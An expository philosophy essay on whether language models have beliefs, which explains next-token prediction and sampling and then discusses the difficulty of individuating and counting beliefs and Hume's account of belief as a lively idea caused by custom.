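# Attributing beliefs to AI systems: what belief is, why beliefs are hard to count, and what a dispositional account implies

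## What belief is and what a language model is

People often describe AI systems in the words they use for one another. A user might say that a chatbot knows that Paris is the capital of France. A programmer might say that a coding agent, a system that edits and runs software with little supervision, thinks the settings file is in a folder called "config". Both remarks attribute a belief, since both describe the system as taking something to be true. Philosophers disagree about whether such remarks are ever literally correct. The answer matters outside philosophy because some safety concepts presuppose an answer. For example, *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (2026) says that the MASK evaluation of lying rests on the premise that models have beliefs against which a tester can judge their lies.

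Attributions like these are useful for explaining mistakes. In *Superficialism About Belief, and How We Will Decide That Robots "Believe"*, the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel imagines a nursing robot that left a patient's pills in a drawer yesterday. Someone moves the pills while the robot is away. At pill time it rolls to the old drawer, and the natural explanation is that it thinks the pills are still there. The coding agent is in the same position if a colleague moves the settings file after the agent has listed the folder. In each case, we explain the behaviour by an apparent belief about where the object is rather than by its actual location.

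### Belief and its neighbours

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Belief* (2006) defines belief as the attitude people have whenever they take something to be the case. Most beliefs in this sense are mundane, such as that one has a head or that there is a mug on the desk, and a person can believe something without first reflecting on it. Philosophers therefore use the word differently from everyday English, where "I believe" can signal doubt ("I believe the shop is open") or something close to faith.

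Every belief has a content, which is what the believer takes to be true, and we usually state it with a "that" clause. Other attitudes can have the same content, as when one person hopes that Alpha Centauri hosts intelligent life and another doubts or believes it. Most philosophers take contents to be propositions, which are roughly what sentences express, so the English "snow is white" and the German "Schnee ist weiss" have the same content. The choice of words can still matter when we describe a belief. In the Superman stories, Lois Lane has no idea that her colleague Clark Kent is really Superman. It seems true to say "Lois thinks that Superman is strong" and false to say "Lois thinks that Clark Kent is strong". Likewise, it might be right to say that a coding agent believes that the settings file is in "config" but wrong to say that it believes that the file that crashed the server is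 there, even if the settings file is the one that crashed the server.

An occurrent belief is one that is before the mind now; a standing belief is one that a person holds while attention is elsewhere. Harry finds plaid ties hideous. The thought rarely crosses his mind, and when it does the belief is occurrent, but it would be odd to say that he stops finding them hideous every time he thinks about lunch. The encyclopedia's comparison is with a runner: "Corina runs a six-minute mile" can be true while Corina is asleep, provided there are conditions in which she would run one. At any given moment nearly all of a person's beliefs are standing ones. (Many philosophers call them "dispositional" beliefs, which invites confusion with dispositionalism, a theory about belief in general. One can accept standing beliefs and reject the theory.)

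Beliefs also vary in confidence. A credence is a degree of belief, from 0 (certainty that the content is false) to 1 (certainty that it is true). Bets are a standard way to measure it. If someone's credence that a certain restaurant is open is *p*, then a ticket that pays $1 if it is open and nothing if it is closed is worth *p* × $1 + (1 − *p*) × $0 to her, which is *p* dollars. If she thinks the restaurant is three times as likely to be open as closed, then *p* = 3/4 and she should pay at most 75 cents for the ticket.

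Lotteries are a problem for the view that believing something is just having a high enough credence in it. Someone with one ticket in a large fair lottery may have a credence of 0.9999 that it will lose and still regard the question as open. The same person may simply believe that her son is at school, with a credence well below 0.9999. If that is a fair description of her, no credence threshold separates what she believes from what she doesn't, and some philosophers suspect that belief and credence are two different attitudes.

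Belief is easily confused with assertion and supposition, and the distinction from assertion matters most for language models. Assertion is an act, usually a public one, while belief is a state, and either can occur without the other. A Muscovite in 1937 who thought Stalin's purges wrong had good reason to keep quiet, and a liar asserts what he does not believe. Belief typically leads to assertion, but only in conditions that favour sincerity. Supposition also differs from belief. A mathematician who supposes that there is a largest prime number, in order to refute the idea, reasons from that supposition without believing it.

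A desire can also have the same content as a belief, but it isn't mistaken when that content is false. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science gives the example of Sydney, who walks to the fridge because she wants a beer and thinks there is one inside. If the fridge is empty, her belief is mistaken, while her desire is only unsatisfied.

Knowledge requires more than belief. The traditional analysis defines it as justified true belief. Edmund Gettier criticized that analysis in 1963, but most later accounts still include belief and truth. So the programmer is more cautious in saying "thinks" than the user is in saying "knows". If a colleague has moved the settings file, the agent cannot know that it is in "config", but may still think so. In the Paris example, nobody doubts that the content is true, but it is an open question whether the chatbot has any attitude towards it.

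### How a language model produces text

The chatbot and the coding agent both run on a language model, which is a kind of artificial neural network: a great many simple calculating units in layers. Each unit multiplies the numbers it receives by weights, adds up the results, transforms the sum and passes it on. Raphaël Millière and Cameron Buckner (2026), in *The Philosophy of Language Models*, set out how training determines those weights. Software first cuts text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The network then takes in a stretch of text and computes, for every token in its vocabulary, the probability that this token comes next:

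P(tokenᵢ | token₁, token₂, …, tokenᵢ₋₁)

Given "To be or not to", a trained model might assign the highest probability to "be". During training, an algorithm compares such predictions with the token that follows and adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the error. The training text often contains trillions of words. After training, the weights normally stay fixed, and every conversation with that version of the model uses the same ones.

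The text in the context window changes from one conversation to the next. The window is the stretch of text the model can process at one time, and it holds the developer's instructions, the exchange so far and any documents the user has pasted in. Yesterday's conversation has no effect on today's unless software copies it, or notes about it, into the window.

The network turns each token in the window into a list of numbers and revises these lists layer by layer using the surrounding text. This lets it connect "it" with "class" in "The student chose the class because it was easy". Researchers call the intermediate numbers the model's internal activations. They depend on the text in the window, whereas the weights remain when no one is using the model. The activations are a natural place to look for something like an occurrent belief, and the weights for something like a standing belief, but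 the engineering does not guarantee that either exists.

The last layer gives the probabilities, and a separate routine then picks a token, usually by a weighted random draw called sampling. A setting called temperature controls how often the draw picks something other than the most likely token. The routine adds the chosen token to the end of the text, and the computation runs again for the next one. Suppose that "Paris" has a probability of 0.97 after "The capital of France is" (the figure is invented) and that the routine samples directly from the model's probabilities. The sentence will then continue some other way in about three runs out of a hundred, even though the weights and the prompt are the same.

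A network that has had only this training is a base model. It continues text plausibly but does not reliably follow instructions or hold a conversation. Given a question, it may well produce more questions, as on an exam paper. To turn it into an assistant, developers train it further on example prompts with good responses, and then on human rankings of its answers. This makes helpful, honest and harmless replies more probable, but the model still generates them one token at a time.

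Many recent models also produce a "chain of thought", a passage of written reasoning, before they answer. Because each new token depends on the text already in the window, writing out intermediate steps can help with problems that need too many steps for a single pass through the network. An agent is a model connected to tools. Suppose the model outputs a command to list the contents of a folder. Ordinary software runs the command and puts the result into the context window, and the model continues from there, perhaps with a command to open one of the files. If someone has since moved the settings file out of "config", a coding agent may try to open it there anyway, because the old listing is still in its window.

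### Saying and believing

A chatbot will output "Paris" when a user asks for the capital of France. It may output "The capital of France is Lyon" when the user asks for a false sentence about French geography for a quiz. If the user asks for a scene in which a confused tourist insists that the capital is Marseille, it will write the tourist saying so. The same weights and procedure produce all three sentences. Nobody would credit the system with three beliefs about the French capital, so a sentence is not evidence of a belief merely because the model produced it.

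People can also voice views they don't hold, as actors do. But other people have usually seen how an actor behaves offstage, and they have a lifetime's practice in telling when someone is sincere. A base model has no offstage behaviour to compare, because it was trained to predict whatever text came next, whether in an encyclopedia, an advertisement, a novel or a mistaken forum post. Training on human rankings tends to make the assistant's answers more accurate, but this doesn't show that the assistant holds the views it expresses.

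A language model sometimes contradicts itself within a single answer. In March 2025, Schwitzgebel asked Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet which element is two places to the right of manganese in the periodic table. The reply began with iron, gave iron the atomic number 27, then listed iron as 26 and cobalt as 27, and ended with the correct answer, cobalt. If every sentence expressed a belief, the model would have either believed the answer was iron and changed its mind within a few lines, or believed both answers. Newer models may well answer this question correctly, but it would still be hard to infer their beliefs from their sentences.

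Showing that a model's words are meaningful does not show that the model believes anything. A departure board can truthfully display "Platform 4" without believing anything about trains. The philosopher Grindrod draws on Ruth Millikan's theory of language to argue that a model's words have truth conditions because the model produces them by exploiting a mapping between its internal states and the world. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) grants this for the sake of argument, but replies that Grindrod's argument leaves open whether the model does anything intentionally and so cannot justify attributing mental properties to it.

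A language model assigns probabilities to tokens in a particular place, whereas a credence is a degree of belief in a content, so a probability of 0.97 for "Paris" can't simply be read as the model's credence that Paris is the capital. "Paris", "It's Paris" and "the city on the Seine" can all express the same answer but will have quite different probabilities, and in the tourist's scene "Marseille" may be by far the most likely token. Geoff Keeling and Winnie Street, whose work Millière and Buckner discuss, regard getting from token probabilities to credences as an unsolved "bridging problem". Written reasoning doesn't show the model's beliefs directly either. Millière and Buckner cite experiments in which the validity of the reasoning had surprisingly little to do with whether the final answer was right, so a line in a chain of thought such as "the file must be in config" also needs interpreting.

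Some critics go further and say that talk of belief adds nothing here, because next-token prediction already explains everything the model outputs. Alex Grzankowski, Geoff Keeling and colleagues (2025) answer in *Deflating Deflationism* that the two explanations need not compete. A neural explanation of why someone reached for an umbrella does not show that she had no belief about the rain. They add that "it predicts the next token" fits any output after the fact but forecasts hardly any in particular, whereas a well-chosen attribution of a mental state can help an observer anticipate what comes next. This reply seems right, but it only removes a quick argument against machine belief. An argument for machine belief would need evidence beyond the isolated sentence and some account of what belief is.

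### Four views of belief

Philosophers have offered four main kinds of account of belief. David Hume, the eighteenth-century Scottish philosopher, held that a belief is an idea that comes with a distinctive feeling of force or liveliness, and that the causes of this feeling can be studied. Representationalists hold that to believe something is to have a representation with that content stored and used in the right way. Dispositionalists hold that it is to have a suitable pattern of dispositions, which are tendencies to respond in certain ways under certain conditions, as glass tends to break when struck. The fourth kind of account defines a belief by its place in a larger whole. Functionalists define it by its causes, its effects and its relations to other mental states, while interpretationists define it by its part in the interpretation that best makes sense of a system's behaviour as rational.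 An AI system might count as a believer on one of these accounts and not on another. The answer may also depend on whether the candidate is the set of weights, the model running in one particular conversation, or the assistant character that speaks in it.

Most of these views treat belief and consciousness as separate questions. This separation is central to the argument of Grzankowski and colleagues. They argue that a belief may need only an internal state with the right content and causal powers, so everyday talk of what a model believes deserves some weight, while claims that a model has conscious experiences call for much more caution. One could therefore hold that a chatbot believes that Paris is the capital of France but has no conscious experiences. Schwitzgebel disagrees because he thinks the dispositions that make up a belief include dispositions to feel things, such as surprise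 on finding the drawer empty. He concludes that a system with no experiences could be at best a borderline believer. He also expects ordinary usage to depart from his view, as people get used to saying that robots believe things and forget that they ever meant it loosely.

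## Why beliefs are hard to count

We often talk about beliefs as if they were separate items. We say that someone has a few odd beliefs, shares most of her mother's, or gave one up last year. If beliefs were separate items, a person would have a definite number of them, even if nobody could find out what it was. There are good reasons to doubt that such a number exists, and they don't depend on how hard it is to look inside a head or on which of the four views of belief one chooses.

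### Cynthia's fridge

Schwitzgebel (2025), in *Representational Realism and the Problem of Tacit Belief*, describes Cynthia, who believes that there are a few beers in her fridge. Presumably she also believes that there are fewer than 100 bottles in it, fewer than 101, fewer than 16,423,300.6, and so on. She has almost certainly never considered most of these propositions. But she would readily agree to any of them if asked, would be surprised to learn that it was false, and relies on it when she acts, for example by opening the fridge door without bracing for bottles to fall out. These are ordinary grounds for saying that a person believes something. If they are enough here, Cynthia has infinitely many beliefs about the beer in her fridge.

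Counting only what Cynthia has at some point thought about would shorten the list, but it would also exclude things she plainly believes, such as that her fridge is smaller than the building it stands in. Any stopping point in the series also looks arbitrary, because she is as ready to accept "fewer than 101" as "fewer than 100", and the same is true of the next step. She might be unable to grasp a number with more digits than she could read in a lifetime, so perhaps the series isn't strictly endless, but its end would be vague and very far off.

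Schwitzgebel calls this infinity "cheap", but a second version of his case doesn't need it. He takes nine features of the beer, such as its location, price, brand, number and type of container, and supposes that each can be described in ten ways. Cynthia believes, for example, that the kitchen holds at least three cheap beers, that about four bottles are where her household normally keeps them, and that some of the Lucky Lager is in the fridge door. Picking one description for each feature gives 10⁹ combinations, or a billion beliefs. This count requires Cynthia to accept all ten descriptions of each feature together, as she can with "at least three" and "about four". If the descriptions were mutually exclusive, like "exactly three" and "exactly four", she would believe at most one of the combinations. The total rises to about 2.4 billion if a belief may leave some features out, because each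 feature then has eleven options.

Schwitzgebel adds that a belief about where the nearest gas station is, or about when two people started dating, comes with just as many closely related beliefs as the one about the beer. A common response is that the mind stores only a few core beliefs and that the rest are tacit, meaning that the believer can quickly derive them. That might explain how a brain of limited size can have a billion beliefs, but we would still have to decide whether to include the tacit ones when counting Cynthia's.

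### The count depends on the unit

Beliefs are hard to count because there are several reasonable rules for what counts as one belief, and they give very different totals. Philosophers call picking out single things from a group "individuation". Traiger (2009), answering a reader's question on the website AskPhilosophers, uses the example of telling apart the cars in a parking lot. Cars are easier to count because people roughly agree on what one car is.

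Suppose Nadia learns that the library is open this evening, that the trains are running, and that it is raining. Each could be true or false regardless of the others, and she is sure of all three. She has three beliefs if we count the sentences she has learned, but one if we count overall pictures of the evening, since the three facts fit together into a single view. If we count propositions, understood as sets of possible situations, she has 128, because the three facts allow eight possible situations and 128 sets of those situations include the one she believes is actual.

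Three yes-or-no facts allow 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 possible situations. On one well-known theory, a proposition is the set of situations in which it is true. "The library is open" is then a set of four situations, "the library is open and it is raining" is a set of two, and "the library is open or the trains are running" is a set of six. Each of the eight situations can be in a set or out of it, so there are 2⁸ = 256 sets. Nadia is sure which situation she is in, so she believes every proposition that is true in it, which means every set that contains it. Half of the sets, 128, contain it, because each set can be paired with the set of situations it leaves out, and Nadia's situation is in exactly one of the two.

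In general, someone who is sure of *n* independent yes-or-no facts believes 2 to the power (2ⁿ − 1) propositions of this kind.

| Independent facts | Sentences learned | Overall pictures | Possible situations | Propositions believed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 | 1 | 8 | 128 |
| 4 | 4 | 1 | 16 | 32,768 |
| 5 | 5 | 1 | 32 | 2,147,483,648 |

With ten facts, the number in the last column would have 308 digits.

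The choice of unit also changes how much Nadia seems to learn at each step. If she starts with no idea about any of the three facts, she believes only one of the 256 propositions, the set of all eight situations, which is true whatever happens. Learning the first fact brings her total to 16, the second to 64 and the third to 128. She gains one belief each time if we count sentences, but 15, then 48, then 64 if we count propositions.

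A count of sentences depends on how someone happened to phrase things. If Nadia had read a notice saying "All services are normal tonight, but bring an umbrella", she might have come away with exactly the same view of the evening from one sentence, and it would be odd if she therefore had fewer beliefs. Many of the 128 propositions are so contrived that nobody would bother to state them. We could count only the simplest or most natural ones, but we would need a rule for which ones those are, and the number would depend on the rule.

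### How finely to divide contents

If we count one belief per content, we have to know when two contents are the same. In a standard example, ancient astronomers called Venus Hesperus when they saw it in the evening and Phosphorus when they saw it in the morning. Someone who doesn't know that these are the same planet can believe that Hesperus is bright and doubt that Phosphorus is, without reasoning badly. The German logician Gottlob Frege concluded that the two names contribute different things to a thought, even though they refer to the same planet. On his view, "Hesperus is bright" and "Phosphorus is bright" are different contents, so they count as two beliefs.

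Saul Kripke's 1979 case of Pierre suggests that we may have to divide beliefs even more finely. Pierre grows up in France speaking only French. He hears wonderful things about a city called "Londres" and sincerely says "Londres est jolie". Later he moves to an ugly part of London and picks up English from his neighbours without translating it, so he doesn't realize that this is the city he had heard about. He now says "London is not pretty", but he hasn't taken back what he says in French. His French sentence translates as "London is pretty", so he seems to believe that it is, while his English sentence seems to show that he believes the opposite. Even if Pierre were an excellent logician, he couldn't discover the contradiction just by thinking. One way out is to say that he thinks of the city in two ways, so that "London is pretty" can express two different contents, one he accepts and one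 he rejects.

Not everyone accepts such fine divisions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes "Russellian" views, on which a name contributes only the thing it names. These views seem to imply that the Hesperus belief and the Phosphorus belief have the same content. Even if Frege was right about contents, it doesn't follow that there are as many beliefs as contents. Colin McGinn, in *The Bundle Theory of Belief*, considers someone who has long known that Hesperus is Phosphorus and uses the two names interchangeably. McGinn thinks she is in a single state of belief that two propositions describe equally well.

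The theory behind the figure of 128 is at the other extreme. The American philosopher Robert Stalnaker defended it in 1984, and in his version the possible situations are possible worlds, complete ways things could have been. A person's belief state is a set of possible worlds, roughly the ones she hasn't ruled out, and she believes whatever is true in all of them. *Fragmentation and Representation Processing* sets out the theory and its difficulties. The theory handles gradual learning well. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives Stalnaker's example of a child who learns to say "Daddy is a doctor" long before she understands it. He suggests that at some stage she half believes it, because she can rule out some of the possibilities in which it is false but not all.

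Mathematics is the theory's main difficulty. A truth of arithmetic holds in every possible world, so on this theory every such truth is the set of all worlds. "1 + 1 = 2" and "the cosine of 0 is 1" therefore have the same content, and anyone who believes one necessary truth believes them all. Nadia would have believed all of mathematics before she had learned anything, and a small child would have as many mathematical beliefs as a professor of mathematics, namely one. The theory also implies that people believe everything that follows from what they believe, since whatever follows is true in every world where their beliefs are true.

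Stalnaker replied in part that a mathematical belief is about sentences, for instance that the sentence "the cosine of 0 is 1" expresses a truth. Few philosophers have accepted this. He also replied that a person's beliefs come in fragments that guide her on different occasions, an idea Adam Elga and Agustín Rayo have since developed. Their example is a crossword clue asking for an English word that ends in "MT". Someone may fail to solve it even though she would say yes at once if asked whether "dreamt" is such a word, because the information is available to her for answering the question but not for solving the clue.

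Fragments help explain the crossword case, but they don't seem to solve the whole problem. As *Fragmentation and Representation Processing* reports, critics point out that a chess player can have the rules and the position of every piece in mind at once, for the single task of winning, and still not see the winning move that follows from them. Fragments also bring back the problem of counting. If Nadia's mind is in fragments, she no longer has one overall picture of her evening, so we have to ask how many pictures she has and when two occasions differ enough to need separate ones.

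### How much one belief requires

Some beliefs seem impossible to hold without others, which makes it unclear when someone has a given belief. In *Some Evidence Against Narrow Causal Accounts of Belief*, a chapter of a book he published in 1983, the philosopher Stephen Stich describes Mrs. T, who worked for his family when he was a child. She had followed politics closely as a young woman, and the assassination of President William McKinley in 1901 had shocked her. In her sixties she still often told the story and explained its effects. In her seventies her memory began to fail, although her reasoning seemed unaffected. She forgot recent events first, then the difference between the Senate and the House, and later what a president does and who George Washington was.

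A few weeks before her death, Stich asked her what had happened to McKinley, and she said that he was assassinated. She could not say whether he was alive or dead. She didn't know what an assassination was, or whether people die of it, or what dying is. When Stich asked whether she herself had died, she replied that she didn't remember what that was. Then he asked about McKinley again, and she gave the same answer as before. (Stich says that he has idealized the case somewhat, by leaving out any decline other than loss of memory.)

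Nearly everyone Stich asked said that by then Mrs. T no longer believed that McKinley was assassinated. That seems right. But she had believed it when she was well, and she had given the same answer throughout. She lost the surrounding knowledge a piece at a time, so any date we chose for the end of the belief would be arbitrary. An exact count of her beliefs halfway through the illness would have to include this one or leave it out, and neither would be quite accurate.

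Stich also gives milder cases. His eight-year-old son could say "E = mc²", but Stich was strongly inclined to think that the belief behind the words was very different from the one the boy would express after ten years of studying science. Stich also imagines future scientists who have a radically different theory of hydrogen but agree with us that the airship Hindenburg exploded because it was full of hydrogen. He reports that people with no philosophical training tend to feel that these scientists both do and don't share our belief.

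Stich warns that these intuitions can shift when someone frames the question differently. There is also evidence against at least one of his other claims about ordinary thinking, that the everyday concept of belief is "broad", meaning that what a person believes depends partly on the world outside her head. Claire Hewson tested this claim and found that people favour a narrow concept instead. The judgment about Mrs. T is probably safer than most, because her loss was so extreme.

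Holism is the view that the content of a belief depends to a large degree on the believer's other beliefs. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates it with Ani and Sanjay, who both believe that salmon are fish. Ani also thinks that whales are fish, and Sanjay doesn't, but it is natural to say that they believe exactly the same thing about salmon. Now suppose Ani's other views gradually get stranger, until she thinks that a fish is any animal on Earth that Martians regularly meet, and that leopards and banana slugs are therefore fish too. By then she plainly means something else by "salmon are fish", but there is no obvious point at which the meaning changed. The holist concludes that sameness of belief is a matter of degree, and that even the initial disagreement about whales made the content of Ani's belief about salmon slightly different from Sanjay's.

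If strict holism is true, two people almost never share a belief, and Nadia slightly changes many of her old beliefs whenever she acquires a new one. That is hard to accept, since Shakespeare and a modern doctor both believe that blood is red, despite knowing very different things about blood. A holist could answer that some differences in surrounding beliefs matter much more than others, but according to the encyclopedia, nobody has produced an influential account of which ones matter more.

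The philosopher Donald Davidson drew a more radical conclusion from holism. He denied that a dog that chases a squirrel up a tree and barks at the trunk believes that the squirrel is in the tree, although we would naturally say that it does. He argued that a belief about a tree requires many other beliefs, such as that trees have roots and need water, and he thought that a dog's mental life was too simple for that. His critics reply that dogs know a good deal about trees that people tend to ignore, including how they smell and how they are used to mark territory. They add that someone can apparently believe that boron is an element while knowing almost nothing else about boron. It seems that a belief can sometimes require very few others.

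Beliefs are hard to count because we have no agreed measure of how much of the network of beliefs any one belief needs, or of how much change in the network turns it into a different belief. Dependence alone would not prevent counting, since a census can count siblings even though nobody can be a sibling alone. McGinn proposes counting bundles of beliefs instead. His belief that the goldfish in his pond are thriving comes with beliefs about how he got them, how many there are and how they get on with the frogs, and he thinks that no member of the bundle could exist in isolation. This fits the way people take in a whole scene at a glance. But bundles are no easier to count than beliefs, because nothing obvious marks where one stops and the next begins. The belief that he has a pond in his garden belongs with his beliefs about the goldfish, and presumably also with his beliefs about his house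 and his neighbours.

### Believing and being disposed to believe

Some of the apparent excess comes from counting things a person would come to believe as things she already believes. Suppose there is a spider on the wall behind you. You are disposed to believe it is there, because you would believe it if you turned round, but you don't believe it yet. Robert Audi's 1994 paper "Dispositional Beliefs and Dispositions to Believe" is about this distinction. Its "dispositional beliefs" are standing beliefs, which a person already has.

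The spider is an easy case because you lack the evidence. Schwitzgebel gives a harder one in which you have it. A whole number is divisible by 3 only if the sum of its digits is. The digits of 112 add up to 4, so 112 is not divisible by 3. A reader who knew the rule could have worked this out in a second or two at any time. But unless she spends a lot of time thinking about divisibility, it seems that before doing the sum she was only disposed to believe this and didn't yet believe it.

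Cynthia may never have considered whether there are fewer than 101 beers in her fridge, yet we say she already believes it, probably because she is ready to react as if it were true. If she opened the door and found 101 bottles, she would be astonished without having to work anything out. Someone who reads in passing that a teacher divided 112 sweets equally among three children will probably not notice the mistake, even though they could work out in a moment that 112 isn't divisible by 3. Speed alone doesn't separate the two cases, since Cynthia could also reach her answer in a moment, and speed is a matter of degree. Readiness varies too. A person who divides numbers by 3 all day may notice the mistake about the sweets as readily as Cynthia would notice the extra bottles, and other people will fall somewhere in between.

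Counting everything that follows from what a person accepts as one of her beliefs gives absurd results, though it would be simpler. She would believe every distant theorem of any mathematics whose axioms she accepts. Worse, if she had even one pair of contradictory beliefs, she would arguably believe everything. Suppose Pierre really does believe both that London is pretty and that it is not. The first belief implies that London is pretty or the moon is made of cheese. Together with the second, that implies that the moon is made of cheese, which Pierre obviously doesn't believe. These steps are short and valid in standard logic, and they would lead just as well to any other conclusion.

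Audi's distinction therefore excludes a great many candidate beliefs, but it doesn't give us a way to count the rest. Most of Cynthia's billion beliefs about beer still count as beliefs, because she is as ready to rely on one of them as on another.

### What depends on a count

Whether most of a person's beliefs are true can depend on what we count as one belief. Suppose Nadia is right about the trains and the rain, but the library is closed. Two of her three sentences are true, and her one overall picture is false. Of the 128 propositions she believes, exactly 64 are true, because a true one must contain both the situation she thinks she is in and the one she is really in, while each of the other six situations can be in or out (2⁶ = 64). If she is wrong about all three facts, none of her sentences is true, but the same calculation still gives 64 true propositions, so counting propositions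 does not distinguish being wrong about one fact from being wrong about all three.

Suppose Cynthia gets up from the couch for a beer, not knowing that her roommate drank the last one this afternoon. She is wrong that there is beer in the fridge, which is the only thing that matters to her at that moment. But she is right that the fridge holds fewer than 100 bottles, fewer than 101, and so on, so she has infinitely many true beliefs about the beer. Anyone who claims that most of a person's beliefs are true, or that two people share most of their beliefs, has to say how they chose which beliefs to count. They can use a questionnaire, but then the percentage only describes the answers to that questionnaire.

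Claims that someone has changed exactly one belief have a similar problem. When Nadia learns that the library is closed, she replaces one sentence, but she also gives up 64 of her 128 propositions and acquires 64 new ones. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy makes a related point with a map. Redrawing a mountain farther north by itself changes the mountain's distance from the coast and the direction a hiker must take to reach the oasis. So if a developer says that she has altered one belief of a language model, such as which city the Eiffel Tower is in, it is fair to ask what has happened to the model's answers about the tower's country and how to get there. Measuring how much the model stores would not help us count its beliefs. Nadia's three facts carry three bits of information if each was equally likely to hold or fail, whether we credit her with one belief, three or 128.

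We can sometimes tell which of two people believes more without counting their beliefs. If Nadia's brother believes everything she does about the evening, and also knows when the library closes, which she doesn't, he believes more. But if she knows about the trains and he knows about the buses, there may be no good answer to which of them believes more.

Perhaps, then, "how many beliefs does she have?" has no answer, even though "does she believe this?" often does. Similarly, anyone can check whether a street map shows a station on a certain corner, but nobody could say how many facts the map shows. In *Dispositionalism, Yay! Representationalism, Boo!*, Schwitzgebel (2023) treats the puzzle as a reason to think of belief as a pattern of dispositions, which people can describe in many overlapping ways. But someone could accept that the number is undefined without accepting his theory. We can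 say that Cynthia believes that there is beer in her fridge, and doesn't believe that the fridge is empty, without knowing what else belongs on a list of her beliefs. However, even the question of whether Mrs. T believed that McKinley was assassinated may have had no answer in the middle of her illness.

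## Hume's account of belief as a feeling with causes

David Hume asked what believing something adds to thinking about it. His question concerns beliefs that a person is currently thinking about, unlike the billion beliefs about beer that Cynthia was ready to rely on, almost none of which had ever crossed her mind. Hume answered the question in *A Treatise of Human Nature* (1739–40) and, more briefly, in *An Enquiry concerning Human Understanding* (1748). His answer combines an account of how belief feels with an account of what causes it, and a critic can reject either one and keep the other.

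### The same idea, conceived differently

Hume calls everything in the mind a perception and divides perceptions into impressions and ideas. Impressions are what we have when we see, hear or feel something, and they include pains and passions. Ideas are the copies of impressions that we use in thinking. Someone who scalds her hand has an impression of pain, and when she remembers it the next day she has only an idea of it. In *Of the nature of the idea or belief*, a section of the *Treatise*, Hume says that impressions and ideas differ only in "force and vivacity", which is roughly how strongly they strike the mind.

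Suppose someone tells you that Julius Caesar died in his bed. You don't believe it, but you understand it perfectly well, and Hume infers that you form all the same ideas as the speaker. So the difference between believing the claim and rejecting it can't lie in what the two of you are thinking of. (Hume restricts this argument to matters of fact. He held that nobody can even conceive the opposite of something demonstrated, as in mathematics, so there is no rejected alternative to compare.)

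In the *Appendix* that he published with the last volume of the *Treatise* in 1740, Hume gives two arguments that belief is not an extra idea, such as the idea of existence or reality, which the believer attaches to the thought of Caesar in bed. The first is that we have no separate idea of existence, because thinking of a thing and thinking of it as existing are the same thought. The second is that the mind can combine its ideas however it likes, so if belief were only one more idea, we could believe whatever we pleased, and we plainly can't. In the *Enquiry* section *Sceptical Solution of these Doubts*, Hume gives the example of a man's head on a horse's body, which anyone can imagine but nobody can decide to believe in.

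Hume concludes that belief changes how we conceive an idea without changing its content. He compares an idea to a shade of colour, which can become brighter but becomes a different shade if it changes in any other way. Similarly, he thinks, the idea of Caesar in bed can become more or less lively, but any other change would make it a different idea. He therefore defines a belief as "A lively idea related to or associated with a present impression".

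Hume's argument that we can't believe at will is good, but it proves less than he wanted. It shows that belief isn't something we can add by choice. But we can't acquire a habit just by deciding to have it either, so belief could be an involuntary habit. Hume also assumes that if believing an idea doesn't differ from merely conceiving it in content, it must differ in the manner of conceiving. Marušić (2011), in *Belief and Introspective Knowledge in Treatise 1.3.7*, traces this assumption to Hume's confidence that we know immediately when we believe something, and that only the intrinsic features of a perception can be known in this way. If we don't share that confidence, we can allow that the difference might lie in an idea's effects, which a person can't always identify by looking inward.

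### History, romance and poetry

Hume compares two people reading the same book, one as a true history and the other as a romance. He says that they receive the same ideas in the same order and understand the author in the same sense. But the reader who takes it for history has a livelier conception of the events, enters further into the characters' concerns, and even forms some notion of their faces and bearing. The other has a "faint and languid" conception of all this and gets little from the book apart from its style.

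This is hard to accept as a description of reading. Many people have a far clearer picture of a character in a favourite novel than of anyone in a history textbook. Hume seems to have seen the problem within about a year. In a passage that the *Appendix* adds to *Of the influence of belief*, he allowed that a poem may depict an object more vividly than a history does, but insisted that the poem's ideas still feel different from the ones we believe. He also admitted that he had been wrong to say that two ideas of the same object can differ only in force and vivacity, and that it would have been nearer the truth to say that they can differ only in feeling.

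Jacovides (2024), in *Hume's Second Thoughts About Belief*, argues that the example of poetry led Hume to make this change, which left him with two kinds of vivacity. Jacovides calls the brightness of a mental picture phenomenological vivacity, and the feeling peculiar to belief doxastic vivacity. Imagining Dracula biting Lucy probably has more phenomenological vivacity than believing that Dover is the capital of Delaware, but only the belief about Dover has doxastic vivacity.

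This feeling is hard to describe. Hume tries "force", "solidity", "firmness" and "steadiness", admits that no word quite fits, and appeals to everyone's own experience. In the *Enquiry*, he compares defining it to defining cold for a creature that had never felt it. In one of his better illustrations, which Jacovides quotes, two people went through the same event, but one has forgotten it. He follows his friend's description without recalling anything, until he suddenly remembers and the same ideas feel different. Something does seem to change while the content stays the same. But if he trusted his friend, he would have believed the description already, so the example may show what it is like to start remembering rather than to start believing.

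Another objection is that the revised definition is empty. If a belief is an idea with a special feeling, and all we can say about the feeling is that beliefs have it, we haven't learned much. Jacovides considers the reply that Hume is still committed to claims that could be false, such as that every belief depends on an image and involves a feeling. I think most readers would agree that it is better to reply that Hume never meant the definition to stand without his account of what causes belief.

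### What causes the feeling

In *Of the causes of belief*, Hume investigates the causes of belief through observation. He changes one circumstance at a time and notes whether belief still follows.

Hume begins with repeated conjunction. A person who sees a flame for the first time can't tell by looking that it will be hot. After often finding flame and heat together, they expect heat as soon as they see a flame. The flame looks the same on both occasions, so the sight of it can't produce the belief without the past experience.

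In Hume's account, repeatedly seeing one thing follow another produces custom, or habit, a tendency to pass from the first to the second without reasoning. He denies that this is a hidden argument, because reason would draw the same conclusion from one instance as from a thousand exactly like it, whereas we need repeated instances. His example is a traveller who stops at a river without recalling cases of drowning or working out what would happen if he went on. The idea of water brings to mind sinking, and sinking brings to mind suffocation, before he has time to reflect. So experience can produce a belief even when the believer doesn't think of that experience.

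People sometimes learn the cause of something from a single careful experiment, even though one instance can't create a habit. Hume answers that millions of other cases have accustomed us to the general principle that like objects in like circumstances have like effects, and this habit covers the new case.

Custom also needs something present to work on. If we only imagine a flame, the thought of heat still follows, but we don't believe that anything near us is hot. Hume concludes that the process must start from an impression or from something in memory. Someone who finds the ruins of grand buildings in a desert infers that civilized people once lived there, but he would never have inferred this without finding the ruins. Even our beliefs about ancient history start from the page in front of us and go back from one person's testimony to another's.

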